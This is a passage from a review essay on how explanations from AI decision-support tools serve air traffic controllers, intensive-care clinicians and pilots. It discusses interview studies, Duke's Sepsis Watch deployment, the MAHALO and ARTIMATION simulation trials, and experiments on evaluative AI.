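| Answering a supervisor | 7 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Settling a disagreement with the AI | 4 |
| Adjusting the AI's advice | 4 |
| Balancing several objectives | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
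| Acting on advice that matches their own view | 0, and 1 on request |

Controllers also expressed a strong need for explanations for the other two purposes, which were checking that advice was safe and finding out whether the AI favoured some aircraft over others.

Demand was highest for reports and supervisors, but the controllers ranked these as the least important of the 11 purposes because they don't affect the quality of live work. They ranked safety highest. With only eight people, the differences in ranking could be due to chance, but demand and importance might also differ because writing reports is a chore that controllers would like help with. Some of the help they asked for, such as radar replays and automatic transcripts, would save time without revealing anything about the model.

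Two controllers liked the idea of AI writing a report "in a way that protects me". An accident investigator would instead want a record of what the system displayed at the time. If software writes the reasons afterwards, the report may justify the decision without showing what led to it. A tool for controllers should therefore store its advice and reasons as they first appeared, and keep them separate from any text it drafts later.

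Only half of the controllers wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the AI, although an explanation seems most likely to change a decision in that situation. One said there was usually no need for reasons after rejecting the advice. Another thought an explanation could completely change the decision if the AI had noticed something the controller had missed. Explanations may also fail to win over sceptics. Five controllers considered them unnecessary when they doubted an unfamiliar system, and one of the five said that someone who distrusts a system will also distrust its reasons.

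The controllers were talking about an imagined tool, so the counts reflect what they expect to want, not what they would open during a shift. Still, Fennedy and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar findings, in which controllers preferred a display with no explanation.

### What intensive-care staff expect

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units in 2024. The participants looked at a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score, and that lists the three main factors behind each prediction.

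Six participants said the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. A nurse contrasted choosing a bed for someone, which needs little explanation, with diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Eleven participants said their trust would come from repeated use, consistent performance and accurate predictions. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first encounter a tool and less once they have seen it work.

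That conclusion is plausible, and it fits the interviews with TREWS users, who after six months relied mostly on what they had seen the system do. But Rahman and colleagues interviewed each person once, and none of the 14 reported having used an AI-driven tool, so the participants were predicting how their needs would change.

Clinical experience, as distinct from experience with the tool, may also affect who needs explanations. Rahman and colleagues report that junior staff would benefit more from them because they are still learning to reason about patients, although only two participants raised this. In Zhu and colleagues' test of AICare, senior doctors inspected the AI's output more closely than junior doctors did. Both findings can be true if juniors use explanations to learn and seniors use them to test the AI, but neither study is large enough to establish this.

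The prototype also showed the factors from two explanation methods side by side, and the methods sometimes disagreed. For one patient, the vital sign that set off the alarm was the first method's top factor but did not appear among the second method's factors. Participants were not very concerned about such disagreements as long as the prediction was right. Twelve said they would treat an alert as a prompt to review the patient and would weigh it with everything else they knew. An imperfect list of factors does limited harm if someone is going to the bedside anyway. However, every prediction in the exercise was correct, so the interviews provide little evidence about what happens when a convincing explanation accompanies a false alarm.

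One junior doctor worried that AI outputs could become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over a colleague's gut feeling. Even if a clinician reads an explanation with suitable caution, it may sound much more certain when they repeat it to another clinician.

### What each moment has room for

The interviews and the experience at Duke suggest sorting explanations by when people use them.

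| Moment | Who uses the explanation | What there is room for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trainees, instructors and staff new to the tool | Full reasoning, rejected alternatives and known failures |
| Live decision | The person about to act | A few words or a mark on the usual display, with more on request |
| Handover | The person taking over | What the AI flagged, what someone decided about it and what remains to be done |
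| Later review | Supervisors, investigators, developers and the expert | A replay with the advice and reasons as they first appeared |

Controllers already receive most of their explanations in training. According to Fennedy and colleagues' interviewees, instructors pause the simulator when a scenario becomes too complex and talk it through. When a trainee handles live traffic, the instructor points at the radar screen and speaks, because written instructions would take too long. The instructor also writes or draws the details on a form to discuss afterwards. An AI tool could likewise give quick explanations during live work and leave the details for later. It might also help trainees who don't ask questions for fear of looking foolish, because they could open an explanation in private.

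For live work, the controllers proposed a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant aircraft or show a few keywords. One controller wanted explanations at least two or three minutes before a conflict alert. A button keeps the display clear, but it only helps people who realise they have something to ask. This was the weakness of the first version of Penda Health's AI Consult.

Handover has received less attention than the other moments, although it is when advice passes to someone who has not seen the screen. At Duke, the nurse who monitors sepsis alerts writes a standard note in the patient's record once a doctor has confirmed that treatment is needed. The doctor who admits the patient to a ward can then complete whatever is outstanding. The note records what people decided, which is probably more useful at that point than the model's reasons. For the surgical patient in the invented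 example, the handover note might read "sepsis alert at 14:10, doctor suspects a leak, antibiotics given, repeat lactate due at 16:00", and attribution scores would add nothing useful to it.

Reviewers have time for much more detail. The controllers wanted it alongside the radar replay, because a bare instruction such as "turn left" is hard to judge without seeing the surrounding traffic. Different reviewers also need different material. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), a study of Duke's preparations for its sepsis system, found that statistics persuaded hospital administrators, while front-line clinicians found individual cases more convincing. A clinician who reads about a patient she missed but the system caught gets both an explanation and some evidence that the system works, although a few well-chosen cases can make a poor system look good.

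### Sepsis Watch, a system without explanations

Duke's emergency department began using Sepsis Watch on 5 November 2018. The system breaks most of the rules for a well-integrated tool, because its deep-learning model provides no explanation for its predictions, it runs in a separate app on a tablet, and a nurse has to watch the tablet and telephone the doctors. Nurses still used it continuously during the six-month pilot, and in June 2019 Duke extended it to two community hospitals. Its developers describe the project in two papers. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) concentrates on trust, and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on how they built and introduced the system.

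The hospital had already tried pop-up alerts in the health record. The pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Clinicians also told the developers that most failures in sepsis care came after detection, when nobody made sure the remaining steps happened. The hospital's figures support this. In the emergency department, 1,377 adults developed sepsis over six months of 2018. Within three hours, 90% had blood cultures taken, 77% had a lactate test and 62% received antibiotics, but only 51% got all three.

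The developers trained the model on about 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour, it estimates each patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A second program checks every five minutes whether each patient already meets the criteria. The app shows patients who meet them as black cards and those at high risk as red cards. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk. At the threshold for a red card, the model was right about one time in five.

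Clinical leaders chose a model that predicted better over one that people could interpret. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes but much the same treatment for all of them, and that experts disagree about the diagnosis. Sendak and colleagues add that doctors routinely act on laboratory tests without knowing how the tests work, because they know how reliable the results are. Instead of explanations, staff received validation evidence on a one-page "Model Facts" sheet based on a drug label. It covered the model's purpose, measured performance and warnings, such as one against using it in intensive care without further evaluation.

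The app was separate because the team and the supplier concluded that the hospital's record system could not handle the model's calculations. Duke therefore built connections to pull data out of the record system every five minutes.

### Why the nurses received the alerts

The developers thought that emergency doctors, already worn out by alerts, should not receive more. They chose the rapid response nurses instead, who care for deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. One nurse per shift carried the tablet, checked the flagged patients and telephoned the doctor in charge of each. The nurse could not diagnose sepsis or start treatment. A patient moved to the app's treatment list only after the doctor agreed, and the nurse then tracked each step until it was complete.

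The team also set the threshold for red cards partly by how many alerts one nurse could handle, ideally up to four an hour.

Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors between January and April 2019. The doctors did not think they were the right users either. They considered themselves good at recognising sepsis and thought the system would help trainees or smaller hospitals more. They may have been right about recognising it, but the 51% figure suggests their department still needed help completing treatment.

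Doctors said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person, but they also complained about the calls. One described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it contained nothing new. Another had noticed that a call seemed to come about an hour after they ordered blood cultures. This is plausible, because the model's inputs include things clinicians do when they suspect an infection, such as measuring lactate or giving antibiotics. In such cases, the call partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. A feature attribution might have made this pattern obvious to the developers, who could act on it, but would have given the doctor little help with the patient.

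### What nurses said when doctors asked why

Doctors sometimes wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient who did not look septic. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm". Another nurse told Sandhu that she could see only the colour the model had assigned.

The nurses therefore started preparing their own reasons, a step the developers had not planned. Before calling the doctor, they read the complaint, history, test results and, above all, the emergency staff's notes in the patient's record. A nurse might then mention that the patient had come in with a cough and had already had a lactate test and antibiotics, and ask whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis.

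These reasons came from the patient's record, and nobody knows whether the model gave weight to the same facts. A language model's written rationale has the same problem, but these reasons were more useful than most such rationales because the doctor could check each fact and question a nurse who knew the case. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need to be explainable but model outputs don't, and that getting from a model output to a clinical decision takes a good deal of work.

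The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied that work for the research institute Data & Society. They call it "repair work" because the system had disrupted the hospital's hierarchy and its usual flow of information, and the nurses had to repair both. Nurses were now phoning doctors they hardly knew to raise a diagnosis the doctors had not mentioned. They learned the doctors' schedules, asked how they were in order to judge their mood, and used their own clinical knowledge to make the call worth taking. Sandhu found that they also grouped several patients into one call and avoided calling just before a shift change. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue this kind of work.

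Some doctors initially feared that a recorded warning could expose them to a malpractice claim if they chose not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. Nurses also had to deal with this fear, and took care not to argue when a doctor disagreed.

Putting a person between the model and the doctor also caused delays. Nurses felt uneasy calling about a patient with few test results, so they sometimes waited for more. If the doctor was resuscitating someone, it could take an hour or two to get through. These delays shorten the warning an early prediction is supposed to give, and the patients with the least information in their records are often flagged earliest.

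Duke changed the process in response to complaints. Nurses no longer had to call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already begun treatment. When a drug was ordered but not yet given, they now called the bedside nurse directly instead of expecting a charge nurse to pass on the message. The developers also made the model's graphs of each patient's risk over time less prominent and raised the limit on nurses' written comments from 80 to 200 characters, so that they had more room to record what people had found out.

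### Did patients benefit?

Duke's reported improvements are large, but the evidence for them is weak. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says that the share of patients receiving the required three-hour treatment doubled after the launch. HIMSS's *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, a 2023 brochure, reports that the share rose from 31% to 68% at Duke University Hospital and that deaths from sepsis fell from 8% to 5.5% across Duke's three hospitals.

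Neither source has a comparison group. HIMSS, a health technology organisation, uses the brochure to promote its own scheme for rating hospitals' record systems. The brochure's starting figure of 31% differs from the developers' 51% for the same hospital, probably because SEP-1, the official American measure, includes more than the three items the developers counted. The government began requiring hospitals to report SEP-1 in 2015, and public reporting was coming when the project began, so Duke had strong reasons to improve with or without AI.

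The developers registered a study comparing results before and after the launch. They had considered randomising but feared that a small group of trained nurses would carry their new habits over to the comparison patients. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists the study as completed. The study's main outcome is completion of the treatment steps, which may be a poor guide to survival. Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed 17 observational studies and found no moderate- or high-level evidence linking SEP-1 compliance or the introduction of SEP-1 to deaths from sepsis.

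Another hospital system provides somewhat better evidence. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that after two emergency departments introduced a different model, completion of sepsis treatment rose by 5.0 percentage points and in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Patients received antibiotics sooner when a nurse reported having notified the doctor, which happened in about 55% of cases. The notification may have sped up treatment, but nurses may also have been more likely to notify doctors about obviously ill patients, who would have received antibiotics quickly anyway.

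### The case for changing the work

A designer who fits AI into existing work also accepts that work's flaws. At Duke, the design that best fit existing practice would have been a better pop-up for the same doctors, with a clear reason attached. But those doctors had learned to cancel pop-ups, and nobody would have been responsible for the steps after detection. A doctor might have understood the alert and ordered antibiotics, and the repeat tests could still have been missed.

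New roles can also free up time for doctors in a way that no interface can. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading a flagged patient's record takes five minutes and discussing the patient by telephone takes one. For the 21 patients flagged on an average day at Duke, that means 105 minutes of reading and 21 minutes of calls. If the alerts go to emergency doctors, they must find the 105 minutes or act without reading the records. If the alerts go to a nurse, the doctors need only the 21 minutes for calls, and they get a summary from someone who has read the record. Shortening an on-screen explanation from 20 seconds to 10 would save the doctors less than four minutes a day.

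Changing the sequence of work can help in a similar way. Duke kept a flagged patient on the first list until the nurse and doctor had spoken, so somebody had to make a decision. Penda also changed the sequence when it replaced a button with automatic checks, and any form of cognitive forcing does the same. Experts may dislike these changes at first. Developers who test a tool only by whether it leaves people's habits undisturbed will reject such changes before finding out whether they work.

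Some improvements to care don't come from explanation. Sendak and colleagues report that Intermountain Health Care, an American hospital group, cut pressure sores by 80% after reducing 30 pages of guidelines to two simple measures. Staff could presumably still look up the reasons, but the improvement came from making the right action easy.

On this view, interviewers who ask about explanations are also asking the wrong question. Controllers and clinicians can say what they would like to see in their current jobs, but they are much less able to say what they would need in a job that does not exist yet, such as that of a Sepsis Watch nurse at Duke before 2018.

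### The reply

Defenders of the workflow claim can point out that Duke's redesign was cautious. The developers left diagnosis and treatment with the emergency staff, used an existing team of nurses, and called the system a "tool", never "artificial intelligence". They avoided the name "code sepsis" because it would have suggested that a specialist team was taking over the patient. In the last four weeks before the launch, they spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the two groups. They changed one part of the workflow and carefully fitted the system to the rest. Complaints were mostly about points where the fit was poor, such as calls to doctors who had already begun treatment.

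After the redesign, people still needed reasons, but over the telephone instead of on the screen, because each new handover brings in someone who has not seen the evidence and may ask about it. Duke's model gave no explanations, so the nurses had to supply them. A starred lactate value like those TREWS displays might have saved the nurses some reading, or at least shown them where to start, but nobody compared the two arrangements.

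It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. Duke introduced the model at about the same time as a dedicated nurse, a treatment-tracking checklist and weekly performance reports. A nurse with the checklist and a simple scoring rule might have achieved much of the improvement. If so, Sepsis Watch supports changing the work but provides little evidence about deep learning and even less about explanations.

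Existing procedures also help controllers predict what their colleagues will do, which outsiders can miss. One controller in Fennedy and colleagues' study said that there was "no room for creativity" in live traffic, because unusual solutions make a controller unpredictable to the rest of the team. An AI could propose a solution that is more efficient for two aircraft but that a neighbouring controller would not expect. The routine solution would be better for everyone who has to anticipate what those aircraft will do.

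Redesign also takes a lot of staff time. Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours, not counting students and trainees. Duke is a large academic hospital with its own innovation institute. A rural clinic could not copy the project, and might have no rapid response nurse to give the tablet to.

### When each view holds

A hospital can test whether explanation is the problem by imagining that everyone understood every alert perfectly. If patients would then receive better care, a clearer explanation in the existing tools is worth trying. If patients would still wait for care because the alert reaches someone without the time or authority to act, or because nobody follows up, the hospital needs to change how the work is done.

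It is better to fit the explanation into the existing workflow when the person who receives the advice can act on it and the usual procedure works well. Air traffic controllers resolving conflicts, for example, have the authority, the skill and the right display, and their colleagues depend on them to act predictably. A mistake during the change to a new procedure could also kill people within minutes. The TAPAS trials are one such case, in which controllers asked for less information on the radar screen they already used.

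Changing the work makes more sense when measurements show that current practice is failing and the problem is how tasks are divided among staff. Duke met both conditions. It knew that half of its patients missed part of their treatment and that doctors were dismissing alerts. It also had nurses who could take on the role, although some of the burden fell on them in ways the hospital had not planned.

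Managers need a way to try a new role and withdraw it if it fails. Duke ran the model silently for three months before anyone acted on it, set targets in advance and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. A committee of nurses, doctors and managers also met monthly and could change the process. An emergency dispatch centre has less freedom to experiment while calls are coming in, so it would probably have to rehearse a new role in simulation first, with a second dispatcher reading the AI's advice while the first keeps talking to the caller. Designers would then need to write an explanation detailed enough for the second dispatcher to judge the advice, and a sentence short enough for the first to hear between the caller's answers.

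## Matching explanations to how experts reason

An explanation is operationally relevant only if it bears on a choice the expert can make. Otherwise it can be useless even if it describes the model accurately and reaches the right person at the right time. Suppose a tool predicts that a flight will take off 20 minutes late, and correctly attributes most of the delay to the aircraft's late arrival from its previous flight. A controller handling traffic at cruising altitude can do nothing about that. She needs to know when the aircraft will enter her sector and what else will be there.

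Experts may also have questions that explanation methods don't answer. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that helps airline pilots choose another airport when they cannot reach their destination. Of the 32 pilots, three wondered why the tool recommended a particular airport, while 17 wanted to know what the tool took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. A feature attribution would have helped with the first question but not the second.

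Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, found something similar in a Norwegian hospital, where they spent 18 months following a team building a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team's XAI methods did not give clinicians satisfactory explanations, but a simple graph of the prediction did, because clinicians could compare it with their own assessment. Only three clinicians tested the system, on nine infants, and they saw each prediction after deciding on treatment, so the case offers evidence about trust but little about decisions. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) found that clinicians treating sepsis also wanted something to weigh against their own judgement. They were much more interested in AI information on discretionary decisions if it gave accurate evidence from past patients that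 went beyond the published literature.

### MAHALO: advice that matches the controller

An air traffic controller may not need an explanation when a tool proposes what she would have done anyway. Strategic conformance, the match between an AI's solution and the expert's own, is appealing for this reason. MAHALO, a European research project that ended in November 2022, compared it with transparency in simulations of conflicts between aircraft. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, report 35 participating controllers in two countries. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report 34 and analysed data from 32 (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden), after finding faulty data for two.

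Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, with six traffic situations repeated six times each. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that proposed a new heading for one of the two aircraft in a conflict. The researchers varied the source of the advice and the amount of information shown with it.

| What varied | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
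| Source of the advice | Personal: the controller's own habits in the first session | Group: a model trained on many controllers' solutions | Optimised: a model that ignored controllers' preferences and minimised detours while keeping aircraft apart |
| Transparency | A line showing the proposed heading | The line plus a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds | The line, the diagram and a text giving the intended separation |

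Every controller worked through all nine combinations in two traffic situations, A and B. The researchers recorded whether controllers accepted or changed the advice, how quickly they responded, and how much the final separation between the aircraft differed from the proposed one. Controllers also rated their workload, how much they agreed with the advice, how well they understood it, and how similar it was to their own solution.

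The source of the advice had significant main effects, though not on every measure in every situation, and the preferred source varied by situation.

| Simulation | Advice with the highest agreement | Advice rated most like the controller's own |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Optimised |
| Italy, B | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised | Personal and optimised |
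| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Personal and group |

Changes to the advice were similarly inconsistent. In Italy's situation A, the separation controllers chose differed on average by 0.54 nautical miles from the one proposed in the optimised advice, and by 1.62 miles from the one in the personal advice. In Sweden's situation A, the pattern was reversed, with averages of 2.02 miles for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice. The source of the advice affected response time only in Sweden's situation A, where controllers reacted faster to personal advice than to group advice.

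A likely reason for the mixed results is that the personal advice was often only loosely tailored to the controller. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller, so they based the personal versions on consistent patterns in six attempts at each situation. But most controllers were inconsistent in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they kept the two. The optimised model also differed between the two sites, with a target separation of about 7 miles and early advice in Italy, but more than 10 miles and late advice in Sweden.

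In all three situations where agreement differed, controllers agreed most with the advice they considered most like their own, regardless of how the researchers had labeled it. This supports the idea behind strategic conformance, although controllers gave both ratings during the same pause, so one may have influenced the other. An earlier project, MUFASA, tested exact matches by showing 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions. According to Westin and colleagues, controllers accepted these replays more often than other advice and responded to them faster.

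Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure, though responses tended to be less favourable when controllers saw more information. Westin and colleagues think the extra information made it easier for controllers to see when the AI's separation differed from the one they preferred. To examine this, they split the controllers at each site by how close their usual separation was to the optimised model's. The closer half generally responded as well or better when they saw more information, and the other half generally responded worse. But the groups had only seven or nine people each. Of the 84 possible comparisons across seven measures, three displays and four simulations, eleven were significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

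If this account is right, acceptance is a poor measure of an explanation. Suppose a controller reads that the AI is aiming for 6 miles, decides she prefers 9, and changes the heading. She has made good use of the explanation, but her change would lower its acceptance score.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that the results favour highly personalised advice with little transparency, arguing that controllers don't need to know why a system is doing the right thing. This conclusion fits the Swedish results better than the Italian ones. It also depends on controllers correctly judging what the right thing is, and none of the seven measures recorded whether the traffic ended up safer or more efficient.

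### When agreement adds little

Advice that copies an expert's decisions also copies her mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller chooses between two solutions and picks the worse one in 10 of 100 conflicts. A system that copied her perfectly would agree with her all 100 times, so it would correct none of her mistakes, and her chance of being right would still be 90% when it agreed.

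Now suppose a second tool also picks the worse solution 10 times in 100, but its errors are independent of hers. The two agree in 82 conflicts and are right in 81 of them, so agreement raises her chance of being right to almost 99%. They disagree in the other 18, and she is wrong in 9 of those. An explanation is most useful in these 18 cases, because she needs some way to tell whether she or the tool is right.

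In their guidelines for future systems, Cocchioni and colleagues similarly advise against merely mimicking the controller. If a system departs from the controller's preferences, they want it to be able to explain why its solution is better. Fewer controllers may want such explanations than this suggests, since only half of those Fennedy and colleagues interviewed wanted one when they disagreed with the AI.

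The guidelines also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. Advice can create the extra task of comparing two plans, according to *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, CORDIS's official summary of the project. Giving the advice early may spare her some of that work. But if she sees it first, she gives up the independent judgement that cognitive forcing protects.

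Conformance is more useful when several solutions are equally safe, because a familiar solution is easier to supervise and little is lost by choosing it. But the form of the advice can still push people towards one method. MAHALO's system always turned a single aircraft, which did not suit controllers who preferred to turn both slightly.

### ARTIMATION: three ways to show the same solution

ARTIMATION, another European project, varied how much explanation came with the AI's solution while keeping the solution the same. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) tested three displays with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. A genetic algorithm had already solved each conflict by repeatedly varying and recombining candidate solutions and keeping mostly the best.

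- The plain display showed the new routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would cause a conflict.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the latest solution that would still work if the controller delayed.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and answered questions. All 11 experts said they preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six students favoured the plain display for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

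The explanations do not seem to have helped participants much in understanding why the algorithm had produced its solution. Participants rated their understanding of this between 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5 on average across the three displays for easy conflicts, and 3.4 with all three for hard ones. They also rated the solution itself easiest to understand with the plain display.

Part of the problem was that a map of safe routes does not explain why one flight should take the whole detour. Controllers often adjust several flights so that no single one bears too much of the burden, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. Controllers were unsure which criteria it used. They also objected that the heat map covered important information on the radar, and that the storyboard contained too much information for their task and could hold their attention for too long.

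The experts may have preferred the plain display partly out of habit, since it looked most like their existing tools. But the test conditions otherwise favored the explanations, because participants had up to a minute to study a single conflict and no other traffic to manage. The experts still found the two richer displays too slow. Like the planners in the TAPAS trials, they saw more use for the explanations in training. The plain display also let controllers check a solution's safety because it gave the smallest distance between the aircraft, much like the previews in TAPAS.

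### Two alternatives to recommending and justifying

All of these displays begin with the AI's answer, so the expert has to reason backwards to check whether the facts support it. Klein's fire commanders reasoned forwards, from the situation to a plan. Two groups of researchers have proposed designs that support this forward reasoning.

During normal flight, Zhang and colleagues' "continuous support" lists nearby airports and marks possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. If an emergency occurs, the pilot selects its type and the markings change accordingly. For example, a crosswind that is harmless in normal flight may matter after an engine failure. The system never recommends where to land. A sepsis tool could similarly suggest a laboratory test that would reduce uncertainty about a patient and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

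Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against the possibilities an expert wants to consider. His example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, narrows seven possible conditions to three without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour).

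Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in support. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Conventional explanations help little with this because they mostly give reasons for the AI's answer. Miller accepts that his approach takes more mental effort and suits infrequent decisions where people have time to explore. He also acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

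### One diversion, three designs

In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a passenger has a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Casablanca is about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal, but continuing to Munich would be easier from Faro. The table shows how one pilot would make the decision with each design. The times are invented, and assume 90 seconds to check one airport fully, 20 to glance at flying times to the others, 30 to confirm an existing plan and 20 to weigh up two airports.

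| Stage | Recommend, then justify | Continuous support | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | No display | The pilot looks over the marked airports and picks Casablanca for anything urgent | No display |
| The passenger falls ill | Casablanca appears at the top, with the criteria it meets | The markings change to suit a medical emergency | The pilot proposes Faro |
| Checking | The pilot looks for a reason to reject Casablanca, then glances at flying times to the others | The pilot checks that the plan still holds | The pilot reads the evidence for and against Faro, then does the same for Casablanca |
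| Time after the emergency | 110 seconds | 30 seconds, or 110 if the pilot starts again | 200 seconds |
| Main weakness | The pilot may stop at the first acceptable airport | The plan may not suit the emergency | The pilot may not think to ask about the best airport |

Continuous support moves some of the work to a quieter part of the flight, so it may not reduce the total time. The evaluative design takes 90 seconds longer than the standard one. The extra time might be worthwhile if it stopped a pilot from flying ten minutes further than necessary, but it would be unacceptable for a collision warning.

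Zhang and colleagues compared continuous support, recommendations, a combination of the two and a plain table of airports, with eight pilots using each. They did not test evaluative AI. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combination decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.073). Continuous support alone was not clearly faster than recommendations. Pilots may have rechecked their plan unless a matching recommendation confirmed it. If so, a recommendation is most useful once the pilot has an idea. All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, so the design made no difference to the outcome.

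It may have made a difference when Hamburg airport closed an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, which was filling up with other diverted flights, but the tool's table didn't show traffic. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic there.

| Version | Pilots who overlooked the traffic, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 |
| Recommendations | 6 |
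| Continuous support | 4 |
| Both | 3 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. Continuous support may also have influenced some pilots. It used red to mark slightly wet runways at Berlin and elsewhere, and pilots who considered those runways perfectly usable still found the colour hard to ignore. The marking followed the tool's criteria, which did not match the pilots' judgement.

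Preparation also helped less when events interrupted it. After an engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine. By then the aircraft had moved, so they had to reassess the airports. When Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing but instead needed an airport convenient for passengers. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) builds on the pilot study and argues that a recommendation should either be easy to verify or follow earlier support that has engaged the user with the problem.

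### Tests of evidence without a recommendation

Experiments on evaluative AI have given conflicting results, and all of them involved simpler decisions than a diversion. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that it made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than recommendations did, with a small increase in underreliance. Their system used "weight of evidence", which compares how likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if false. If high lactate were three times as likely in patients with sepsis as in other patients, it would count in favour of sepsis.

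Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. One group, the evaluative group, could click to see evidence for and against, another saw only the AI's estimate, and a third worked alone. The evaluative group had the worst average score, though the differences could easily be due to chance. It took 52 seconds per person, compared with 41 for each of the other groups. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened both sets of evidence every time. That evidence consisted of SHAP scores sorted into two lists, which is not quite the same as evidence about the person's income.

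A newer experiment suggests that average accuracy can hide an effect. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They separated people's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart from the amount of evidence they required before saying yes. If H is the share of real themes that a person detects, F is the share of false ones that the person accepts, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve, then

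ability: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Two hypothetical nurses each assess 100 patients with sepsis and 100 without. The first detects 50 of the real cases and raises 16 false alarms. The second detects 84 and raises 50 false alarms. Both are right about 134 of the 200 patients and both have a d′ of about 1, but the first has a threshold of +0.5 and the second −0.5. With the lower threshold, the second nurse misses 34 fewer septic patients but treats 34 more people unnecessarily.

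In the experiment, accuracy did not differ reliably between groups. Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI, and recommendations with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation.

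Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. Their unaided participants were already very cautious, and a lower threshold might help a ward that misses too many cases of sepsis. Benk and Miller also report that experts were just as susceptible, but they base this on differences in knowledge among members of the public, so it is weak evidence about professionals.

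### Building the profession's own structure into the tool

Another way to follow expert reasoning is to organise the AI's help around the steps that a profession already teaches. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* with 800 people recruited online, who were given 15 documents and 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation over food aid to a refugee camp. Humanitarian negotiators have a standard framework for such preparation, which covers each side's positions and underlying interests, the points of agreement and the limits that neither side will cross.

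One group had only the documents and a notepad, and a second also had a chatbot. A third received the framework already filled in by AI. A fourth started with an empty framework, which the AI filled in as they questioned it and approved its changes. Everyone then answered written questions about the case. The researchers used a language model, which they had checked against two experienced negotiators, to score the answers by the share of relevant points they covered.

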